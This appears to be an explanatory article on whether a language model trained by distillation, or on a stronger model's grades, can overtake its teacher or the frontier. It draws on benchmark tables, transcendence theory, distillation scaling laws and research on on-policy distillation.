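# Can an AI model trained on a stronger model's answers or grades overtake it, and what does that mean for the capability gap?

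## What it means for a follower to overtake its teacher

Developers of AI language models often train a new model with the help of a stronger one, called the teacher. The teacher either supplies answers for the new model to copy or grades the new model's own answers. The new model is called the follower, and so is a developer whose models learn from those of a stronger rival. Sometimes the teacher and follower belong to the same company, which wants a smaller, cheaper version of its own large model. Sometimes the teacher is a competitor's product.

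Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 independent experts. Training a model on a stronger model's answers or grades can cost far less, which is why the practice matters for competition. It is still unclear whether a developer using this cheaper method can ever overtake the leader or only get close.

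### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters to make each token that actually came next slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions.

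Fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same arithmetic on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions followed by good answers, and the model learns to answer that way.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers rather than imitating ones it is given. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as running a program against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. The reward can also come from another model, called a judge. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a common kind of judge, the reward model, which is a language model that developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people preferred. Other judges score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria.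 Reinforcement learning with mechanical checks or rubrics is now "a standard stage" of the work that follows pre-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

A stronger model can therefore write the examples used in fine-tuning or grade the weaker model's answers in reinforcement learning.

### What passes from teacher to follower

Take the sum 5 + 2 × 3, whose answer is 11, and a follower that tends to add before it multiplies.

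In distillation, one model is trained on another's outputs. If the follower copies the teacher this way, the teacher writes out a solution: multiply first, 2 × 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 is 11. Training then makes the follower more likely to produce each token of that text, with the strongest push where it had given the teacher's token a low probability, probably the opening step here. The follower is therefore trained on the method as well as the result.

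Distillation can train a follower on the teacher's full probabilities instead of only its text. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces this approach to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. If a teacher rates a picture 30% likely to show a dog, 20% a cat and 0.5% a car, the follower can learn that dogs resemble cats and not cars, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone. An outsider usually cannot see a rival's probabilities and has to train on its text, which is less efficient. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from an American AI company, points out that answers sampled from a teacher give an unbiased estimate of its probabilities, so training on text alone has the same objective.

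Now suppose that the teacher only grades. The follower writes its own solution, 5 + 2 is 7 and 7 × 3 is 21, and gets back a zero. Thinking Machines Lab use a wrong answer of 21 to make the same point: the follower learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it took the operations in the wrong order or slipped in the arithmetic. The amount of information is easy to work out. If the follower solves a problem with probability *p*, a right-or-wrong grade carries on average

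−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. That is one bit at most, when the follower succeeds half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. On a problem that the follower never solves the grade carries nothing, and the length of the solution makes no difference.

Despite this limitation, grades have the advantage of letting a follower use methods its teacher wouldn't. A follower that reaches 11 by adding 3 to 5 and then adding 3 again earns the full reward, even if the teacher would never have written the sum that way. Copying trains the follower to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so it would push the follower back towards the teacher's method. Grading requires only that the judge, which could be a pocket calculator, can tell a good solution from a bad one.

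In on-policy distillation, a hybrid method, the follower writes the solution and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and finding out only who won. Copying is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions where a novice gets stuck. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player rate each of your moves.

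| Method | Who writes the solution | What the follower receives |
|---|---|---|
| Copying answers | Teacher | Every token of a solution |
| Reinforcement learning | Follower | One number per solution |
| On-policy distillation | Follower | One number per token |

In on-policy distillation, the follower writes the text, but it is still trained to match the teacher, because the penalty falls to zero when the follower's probabilities equal the teacher's. In practice, developers mix these methods, which makes it harder to tell how much of a follower's ability came from its teacher.

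### Three different claims

A small model that "beats its teacher" usually does so on one kind of task. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a clear case from the chip company Nvidia. They fine-tuned a base model with 14 billion parameters on examples in which DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, had written every answer to the programming questions. Then they applied reinforcement learning in one field after another. The scores below are percentages.

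| Test | Follower after fine-tuning | Follower after reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.9 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |

On competitive programming, the follower outscored a teacher almost fifty times its size. The margin is thin, and some of it may come from small differences in testing, because Wang and colleagues took the teacher's scores from official reports where they could. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers left the follower ten points behind, and it passed the teacher only after reinforcement learning. On science questions it stayed eleven points behind. Of the 14 tests the two models share, the follower won five, four of them in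 competitive programming.

Results like this now appear every few months. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a follower with 1.7 billion parameters beat its 4-billion-parameter teacher on average maths score. It was trained with a form of on-policy distillation in which the follower's own successes and failures determine how closely it imitates the teacher. With plain on-policy distillation, it scored well below the teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a follower with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.11% on six tasks, compared with 73.82% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher.

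Beating a fixed teacher across the board is a much stronger claim, and a definition from research on imitation shows where the difference lies. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, consider a model *h* that learns by imitating several sources *f*₁ to *f*ₖ. The model "transcends" its sources if

*R*(*h*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ),

where *R* is the average reward on questions drawn from some test distribution, and the maximum runs over all the sources. With a single teacher, the right-hand side is simply the teacher's average. The definition carries over to a follower that learns in some other way, and nearly everything in it depends on the test distribution. Draw the questions from programming contests, and Nvidia's follower has overtaken DeepSeek's model. Draw them from science exams and it has not. A claim that a follower has overtaken its teacher is incomplete until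 it names the questions.

Both of these claims compare the follower with a fixed teacher, but the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, keeps advancing. A developer that collects a teacher's answers in January and releases its follower in June may well beat the January model, but the teacher's owner has spent those months working on a successor. To catch the frontier, the follower has to improve faster than the leader for long enough to close the leader's head start. A developer could beat a fixed teacher every month without ever doing so. The record so far fits this pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, with Chinese models behind by seven months on average and never by less than four.

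Distillation arguably could not change this even in principle, because it needs a teacher that already exists. In the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it "cannot be directly used to advance state-of-the-art model capabilities". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that a developer with little computing power has a chance of overtaking the frontier only through faster innovation of its own, while copying a leader's methods or training on its models' outputs mainly helps with catching up. The word "directly" matters, because distillation can still help indirectly. Nvidia's follower began as a copy and then improved using a signal from outside its teacher, and Epoch AI's article grants that catching up makes a later leap past the leader easier.

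### Scores, gaps and lags

Comparing a follower with a moving frontier takes a common scale, and two kinds are in wide use.

Elo ratings come from chess, where programs long ago overtook every human player. They rest on the results of games. If player A has a rating *D* points above player B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. After each game, the ratings change according to how far the result differed from the expected score. Arena's *FAQ* explains how the public website rates language models with a similar system, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and each vote counts as a game. An Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. It gives the odds of winning, but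 *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that those odds don't translate into anything beyond beating others.

A composite index combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. No single benchmark lasts long, because strong models soon score near 100% and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 of them into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

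1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI fit all of these numbers together and fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. What ten points are worth depends on the test. A rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on one benchmark, WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on another, ARC-AGI. Nor is there any guarantee that a step from 130 to 140 is the same increase in ability as a step from 140 to 150, since the statistical model, and not some natural unit, sets the spacing.

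There are two ways to state how far behind a follower is on a given scale. The gap is the difference in points between leader and follower on the same date. The lag is the time between a leading model reaching the follower's score and the follower's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) computes it as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the follower's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any leading model had scored at least as high. The leaders in that comparison are closed models, which their owners keep on their own servers, and the followers are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different composite index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already stood at 60. GLM-5.2 therefore had a lag of 3.4 months and a gap of nine points. The lag applies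 only to the score of 51 and does not estimate when the follower will reach 60.

Two releases in April 2026 show how a follower can pass an older model's score without catching the frontier. On 20 April the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI put at 151.6 on the ECI, just above GPT-5 from the previous August. The uncertainty range on that score is about 148 to 159, so the two models could be level. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

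A gap in points does not convert to a lag in months at a fixed rate. On Epoch AI's figures, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of eight points, or four months, in the first months of 2026. Yet OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a step of about the same size. Any forecast of the gap also depends on the leaders' pace. If they gain two points a month, a follower four months behind is eight points short. If their pace then doubles and the follower still reaches each level four months after they do, the gap grows to sixteen points over the next four months, while the lag stays the same. Someone tracking only the lag would miss this change. The latest count, in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December, puts the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

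Whether followers can shrink such a lag or only hold it depends on what they train on. Every training signal has a ceiling, the highest performance it can produce however long training runs. Where is that ceiling for copied answers, a judge's grades, and signals that don't come from a teacher, and does it rise as fast as the frontier?

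## Copying a stronger model's answers

According to a simple argument, a model trained to copy a stronger model's answers can at most match the stronger model. The argument holds under its assumptions, but real training often violates them, and the copying model can sometimes benefit as a result.

### The argument for a ceiling

At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token *a* a probability *p*(*a*), and the follower gives it a probability *q*(*a*). Distillation adjusts the follower's parameters to reduce the loss

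−Σ *p*(*a*) log *q*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. A developer who has only the teacher's text sets *p* to 1 for the token that the teacher wrote and to 0 for the rest. Two refinements are common, and Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, include both in their general formula. One flattens the two models' probabilities, which gives the teacher's second and third choices more weight. The other mixes in the ordinary pre-training loss on real text. In their experiments, followers did best without any flattening, and mixing in real text made little difference.

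The loss is smallest when *q* equals *p* for every token. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 60% and each of the four wrong answers 10%. A follower with the same probabilities has a loss of 1.23, using natural logarithms. A better follower that gave the right answer 90% and divided the rest evenly among the wrong answers would have a loss of 1.54. Training would push its 90% back down towards 60%, because the loss depends only on the teacher's and follower's probabilities, not on which answer is correct.

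Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a more general result, for a learner that copies several sources at once. Each source *f*ᵢ answers a question *x* with its own probabilities. If the learner has unlimited data and can fit any function, it ends up with the average of its sources:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

The expected score depends linearly on these probabilities, so the copy's score is the average of the sources' scores. For example, if three sources score 50%, 60% and 70%, the copy scores 60%. The copy can't beat the best source, because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. If there is only one teacher, the copy gets the same score as the teacher.

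The proof needs four conditions. The copy has to answer by sampling from its probabilities, so that an answer with a probability of 10% comes out one time in ten. Every source has to answer every kind of question equally often. The test has to stay within the kinds of question the sources answered. Finally, the copy has to be exact.

### How a copy can beat its sources

A language model's temperature setting, *τ*, adjusts its probabilities before it samples an answer, by raising each one to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the copy of the teacher in the example scores 60%. At 0.5 it scores 90%. Close to zero, it always gives its most likely answer and scores 100%, because the teacher's errors were spread over four wrong answers, each much less likely than the right one.

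Low temperature doesn't correct a systematic error, a mistake that the teacher repeats on the same kind of case. Suppose the teacher gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. A copy that samples its answers is right 10% of the time, but a copy that always gives its most likely answer is never right. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy can beat its best source at some low temperature if, and only if, it would beat that source by always giving its most likely answer.

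The test used ChessFormer, a small model of 50 million parameters trained on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. ChessFormer learned only from human play, whereas other researchers have trained chess models on the evaluations of Stockfish, a superhuman chess program. Its training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Three versions learned from players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, on a scale closely related to Elo. Each version played 300 games against Stockfish at weakened settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

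At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level near 1500, but at a temperature of 1 they did not exceed their sources. In the weakest version's games, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%. The chance changed little in most positions and a lot in a few. We would expect this pattern if amateurs mostly play sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders, with each player blundering in different places.

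The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players it learned from were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in its training games than in the 1300 set, and less in the 1300 set than in the 1000 set. On this account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does, because the better amateurs all lack much the same knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but the chess experiment did not vary the diversity of play while holding the rating fixed.

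Surpassing a source by denoising its answers matters less when the source is itself a model, because the model's owner can remove scattered errors without training a follower. The owner can lower the model's sampling temperature, which isn't possible with an amateur chess player, or run the model many times on the same question and take the majority answer. A follower that beats its teacher by denoising alone has beaten the teacher as it was sampled, not the teacher at its best.

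Dropping the condition that all sources answer everything equally often opens a second route. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer, each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. Each scores 50% on an exam that mixes the two fields equally. If the lawyer wrote nine-tenths of the training text on law, and the cryptographer nine-tenths of the text on cryptography, an exact copy scores 90%, even at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues, whose definition of transcendence the previous section used, call this skill selection, and they state what it requires of two sources *a* and *b*:

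E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*)) (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0.

Here *r* is a source's score on question *x*, *g* is the probability that an example of *x* came from that source, and the average is over the test questions. This means people have to write more about the things they know.

Selection is easier to arrange with models than with people, because a developer can take maths answers from the best maths model and programs from the best programming model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Learning beyond Teacher*. They used reinforcement learning to turn one model with 4 billion parameters into a maths specialist and, separately, a programming specialist, then trained the original model on both specialists' answers. The resulting model came close to both specialists, averaging 44.3% in maths against the maths specialist's 46.0%, and 60.8% in programming against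 the programming specialist's 61.2%.

The third route is to combine facts from different sources to answer questions that none of them could. One source may give the town where a person was born, and another the country that town is in, though neither could give the person's country of birth. A copy that has learned both facts might be able to. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization, and they call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising.

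They measured all three in a fictional world of people and places. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts about this world and wrote sentences about it.

| Route | What the sources must be like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | All write about everything, with independent errors | Each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts; the copy answered over 80% correctly |
| Selection | Each writes mostly about what it knows | Experts knew 1% or 10% of the facts; with enough experts, the copy came close to 100% |
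| Generalization | Their separate knowledge fits together | The copy answered 34% of two-step questions that no expert could answer; simple guessing got 20% |

Generalization was the hardest. The model needed 80,000 example questions of the same form to reach 34%, and varying the wording of the facts added only three points. The score rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering. But as Abreu and colleagues point out, that turns the problem back into selection, because some expert already knew each step.

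Neither group shows a model trained by copying discover a new skill. Zhang and colleagues write that their results give no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised, and Abreu and colleagues place "skill discovery" outside their framework. The three routes combine and clean up what the sources already contained. That can still produce a model better than any one person, because human knowledge is spread across many people, but a follower that copies one frontier model has much less to combine.

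A follower that copies its teacher inexactly sometimes ends up better than the teacher, though more often it ends up worse. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. A teacher trained on a limited sample has random errors in its answers. A follower trained on those answers learns the strong patterns first and the faint ones slowly or never. Much of the teacher's random error is in the faint patterns, so the follower can end up closer to the truth than its teacher. This process can remove only random errors.

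### How far short copies usually fall

Distillation is usually meant to produce a cheaper model, so most followers are smaller than their teachers, and most never match their teachers' performance. Yang and colleagues measured the shortfall for two followers from the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The scores are average percentages on four maths competitions.

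| Follower | Before training | After copying the teacher's text | After on-policy distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 59.7 |
| 4 billion parameters | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 59.7 |

Copying text closed 9% of the smaller follower's distance to the teacher and 44% of the larger one's. On-policy distillation closed 28% and 61%.

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* reports a similar comparison with the same teacher, on six maths tests that include some easier ones. After ordinary on-policy distillation, student models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 43.2%, 62.8% and 65.7%, against the teacher's 73.8%. They had closed 37%, 71% and 78% of their original gap to the teacher. Larger students closed more of the gap, but going from 4 to 8 billion parameters helped much less than going from 1.7 to 4 billion.

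When a model copies a stronger one, part of the training goes into matching style rather than mathematics. The same paper compares a teacher's probabilities with a follower's, token by token, on 8,192 maths solutions that the follower had written. The two models differed 3.5 times as much on stylistic tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, as on numbers, operators and logical terms. A larger difference gives a stronger training signal, so each stylistic token influenced the follower more than each mathematical one, even where both models had the same mathematical idea.

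*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early and influential study, found the same problem in open models trained on the answers of ChatGPT and similar products. The copies picked up the style and persona of the originals and followed instructions better, but they improved little in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. The crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble seeing these weaknesses. The paper concluded that a developer can protect its lead by pre-training a strong base model, and that a rival with an equally good base can easily imitate the rest.

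The pessimism about problem solving is out of date. In the table above, the 4-billion-parameter follower more than doubled its maths score by copying text alone. But the remark about base models has held up well, since how much a follower gains from copying still depends on the model it started as. A later section examines how much Chinese developers have gained from the outputs of American frontier models, which also depends on the base models they started with.

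Busbridge and colleagues give the most systematic account of the shortfall. They trained teachers and followers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted text from the web. The measure is again a loss, so lower is better. Their formula for the follower's loss *L*_S has the form

*L*_S = *L*_T + *c* (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ.

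*L*_T is the teacher's loss, *N* is the number of parameters in the follower, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *A*, *B* and the exponents are positive constants estimated from the experiments. The factor *c*, also positive, depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the follower could have learned without one. The formula fitted the measurements to within about 1%, including predictions for stronger models than those used to fit it. The teacher's size and training data affected the follower only through the teacher's loss.

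According to this formula, the follower's loss approaches but never falls below the teacher's as the follower grows and trains on more data. In some of the experiments, however, the follower's loss did fall below the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues class these cases as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a model learns from a weaker one and surpasses it. The teachers in their experiments could be smaller than the followers, which is the reverse of a follower learning from a frontier model.

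The experiments also compared copying with ordinary pre-training on real text. On a modest budget, a follower learned more from a good teacher than from the text itself. With enough data, ordinary pre-training always caught up and usually did better, because it finds the best model that the follower's size allows, while distillation finds that model only if the teacher is exactly right for it. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and will use it for only one follower, distillation is never worthwhile. A developer that copies a rival's model avoids that expense because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. It can reach a given level of performance more cheaply, but copying doesn't raise the highest level it can reach. The experiments only covered the prediction of web text, though, and distillation of long reasoning may behave differently.

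### Followers that passed their teachers

Most of the recent cases of a model beating its teacher come from modified versions of on-policy distillation, and in each of those, something besides the teacher's answers shaped the training. The unmodified method seems unlikely to produce such models, since its penalty also falls to zero when the model copies its teacher exactly.

Yang and colleagues exaggerate the teacher. They start by showing that on-policy distillation is a form of reinforcement learning. Let *r* be a third model, usually the follower as it was before training. Give the follower a reward of log *p* − log *r* for each token it writes, which is positive where the teacher finds the token more probable than *r* does. Add a penalty of equal weight for moving away from *r*. The terms in *r* cancel, and what remains is ordinary on-policy distillation. If the reward is multiplied by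 a number *λ*, the best possible follower satisfies

log *q* = log *p* + (*λ* − 1)(log *p* − log *r*),

apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With *λ* = 1, the follower is a copy. With *λ* above 1, it goes beyond the teacher in the direction in which the teacher differs from *r*. Say that reinforcement learning raised the probability of a useful step from 20% in the original model to 40% in the teacher. Setting *λ* to 1.25 then gives the follower 46%.

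With this method, the follower overtook its teacher when the teacher was the same 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The follower averaged 48.0% in maths, against 46.0% for the teacher, and 62.1% in programming, against 61.2%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the maths teacher only to 46.9%, so stopping its training too early does not fully explain the follower's lead. The margins are small, and a *λ* of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores, because exaggeration also magnifies the teacher's quirks. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, the method raised the 4-billion-parameter follower from 42.6% to 45.3%, still more than fourteen points below the teacher.

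The extra signal here is the direction in which the teacher had improved. Yang and colleagues trained the teachers with verifiable rewards, by checking final answers in maths and running programs against tests. The follower moves further in the direction that this training produced.

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* describes the most striking case, the 8-billion-parameter follower that beat its 30-billion-parameter teacher by about two points on average. For each token, the strength of the training signal depends on how far the follower has moved from its base model. The teacher determines only whether that movement should continue, and if its signal points in the opposite direction, the token contributes nothing to training. This keeps training from focusing mostly on style.

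The win was narrower than the average suggests. The follower led on four of the six tests.

| Maths test | Follower (8 billion) | Teacher (30 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 67.5 | 72.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| MATH-500 | 93.7 | 95.7 |

All six are maths tests, and the models answered in a mode that skips their long reasoning before answering. The followers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained with the same teacher and method, scored below the teacher, at 53.1% and 70.6%.

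The extra signal in this case was the follower's earlier training, but the method still needed the teacher. When the researchers removed the teacher's veto in a test with the smallest follower, that model's answers shrank to about six tokens on average and it scored zero on everything. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) notes that the company behind Qwen3 trained the smaller models in the family on the answers and feedback of larger ones. Some of what the method amplified therefore probably came from other teachers.

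A more direct source of extra information is whether the follower's own attempt succeeded, which the method in *Dr. OPD* relies on. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) shows why this helps for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. A small follower can pass a larger teacher partway through ordinary on-policy distillation, then lose most of its lead as training continues. Early in training, the teacher mostly corrects the follower's bad decisions. Later, its corrections mostly remove good decisions that the teacher itself would not have made. The averaging argument predicts this decline, because training converges on a copy of the teacher, which would have no lead. The paper's remedy is to switch off the teacher's correction wherever the follower's attempt succeeded and the teacher preferred something else. Followers trained this way beat the peak reached during ordinary distillation.

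In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built the teacher from the follower itself. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The researchers took four such models and let a copy of each use more experts per token. The copies did worse at first because the additional experts had never been used together. The researchers repaired them by distillation from the original, improved them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and then distilled the result back into the original model with its usual number of experts. The final models often outscored the enlarged teachers on tests of maths, programming and science. They also beat models that had received only reinforcement learning, by up to 6.5 points.

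None of these student models overtook its teacher by faithful imitation alone. Most of them relied on a check of whether answers were right, either directly or through the teacher's earlier training. The wins were mostly in maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and the teachers were mostly modest models far from the frontier.

Most of these methods would also be hard to use for copying a rival's closed model. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the follower has written, and it is simplest when the two models divide text into the same tokens. One improved version of Yang and colleagues' method also requires the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. Researchers have begun to develop on-policy methods that use only the teacher's text, but in all the cases above, they had access to the teacher's internals.

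### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

Several experiments suggest that copying the best model available can backfire, even if the teacher's ability roughly sets the limit on how good the student can get.

When Busbridge and colleagues improved the teacher in pre-training but kept the follower the same, the follower's loss first fell and then rose. A better teacher set a better example but was harder to imitate, and beyond a certain point the difficulty outweighed the benefit. They attribute this effect, called the capacity gap, to how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their sizes.

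Ma found a much stronger version of this effect in on-policy distillation. The follower, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 7.10 out of 100 on 172 difficult programming problems. One teacher was a copy of the follower after reinforcement learning, which Ma calls its future self, and it scored 14.65. Two other teachers scored 30.42 and 34.99. After ten rounds of training with its future self as the teacher, the follower reached 13.55 on average. With either of the stronger teachers, it fell below 4.

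The stronger teachers had damaged the follower's reasoning by making it too short. Before training, the follower typically wrote close to 60,000 tokens of reasoning and then its program. Within five or six rounds, the reasoning had dropped to about 1,500 tokens, too few for problems this hard. There was a similar contrast in maths, where a 1.5-billion-parameter follower rose from 47.4% to 55.2% when taught by its future self, but only to 48.2% when taught by a stronger 32-billion-parameter model.

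In both experiments, the better teacher was the one that gave higher probabilities, on average, to the reasoning the follower wrote before training. Ma noticed this pattern in the programming results afterwards but registered the prediction for maths in advance. It may not hold in general, because both successful teachers were descendants of their followers, and Ma has not tested an unrelated teacher that gives the follower's reasoning equally high probabilities. The result is also less encouraging for copying than it sounds, because creating the future self took 747 million tokens of reinforcement learning, about twenty times the 35 million used in the distillation that followed. The future self's advantage came largely from running programs and scoring the results. The follower recovered 85% of that improvement and finished about one point below its teacher.

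The same effect occurs in a milder form when a model copies finished text. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four models solve the same computing tasks by typing commands, then trained followers on 8,100 records of successful attempts from each. The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such tasks.

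| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8-billion follower | 32-billion follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The weakest teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the strongest followers, and the strongest teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the weakest, probably because DeepSeek showed more of its working. In 13.4% of its actions, DeepSeek had first inspected the file or folder it was about to use or change, compared with 2.5% for Claude, which tended to go straight to the solution. When the researchers excluded these inspections from the training signal, the larger follower's score dropped from 20.6% to 13.8%. Length by itself did not help, since DeepSeek's longest successful records made worse training material than its shortest. For the larger follower, training on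 2,500 unsuccessful records from DeepSeek worked slightly better than training on 8,100 successful ones from Claude.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, tested whether more accurate teachers produce more accurate followers in maths, using nine teachers and followers of three sizes. They used only questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly, so the training answers differed in wording and method but not in correctness. A more accurate teacher did not reliably produce a more accurate follower. They then selected training answers for each question from the correct answers of 30 teachers, preferring those the follower could learn with the least change. They estimated this change from the probability the follower assigned to each answer and from its internal representations of the question and answer. On six tests, a 7-billion-parameter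 follower averaged 60.3% with this selection method and 56.8% with the best alternative method.

Both of these comparisons include only tasks that every teacher could solve, but developers copy a frontier model largely for its answers to problems that weaker models get wrong. The comparisons therefore suggest only that, on problems every teacher can solve, a teacher's strength adds little and how it works matters more. On harder problems the frontier model may be the only teacher available, but followers are also least able to imitate its answers to those problems. So a new frontier model does not raise every follower's prospects by as much as it raises the frontier. In the table above, a teacher thirty points better made both followers about five points worse, and even the best follower reached only about half its teacher's score.

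## Training on a stronger model's grades

When a stronger model grades the follower's answers instead of supplying its own, how far the follower can improve depends on how well the stronger model grades, which can be very different from how well it answers.

### From grades to training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe a typical procedure. For each instruction, the follower writes eight answers. The judge gives each answer a score *s* from 0 to 9, and the training program converts the scores into

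*A*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Training then makes answers with a positive *A* more probable and answers with a negative *A* less probable. Four answers with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, would get values of −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3.

Only score differences within the group affect training, so adding one point to every score would change nothing, and a judge that gave every answer the same score would produce no training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives tied scores as well as how accurate it is. Liu and colleagues reduce ties by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, so an answer on the border between 6 and 7 gets a fractional score.

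Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's judgments in place of people's. Often the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, developers either train a reward model on these preferences or use them to update the model being trained directly. The number of pairs grows quickly as answers are added, with eight answers making 28 pairs, so Liu and colleagues mostly score answers one at a time.

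Preference optimization needs neither a reward model nor new answers during training. The developer collects pairs in which the judge preferred an answer *y*⁺ to an answer *y*⁻. The best-known version, direct preference optimization, then minimizes

−log *σ*(*β* [log(*q*(*y*⁺)/*q*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*q*(*y*⁻)/*q*₀(*y*⁻))]),

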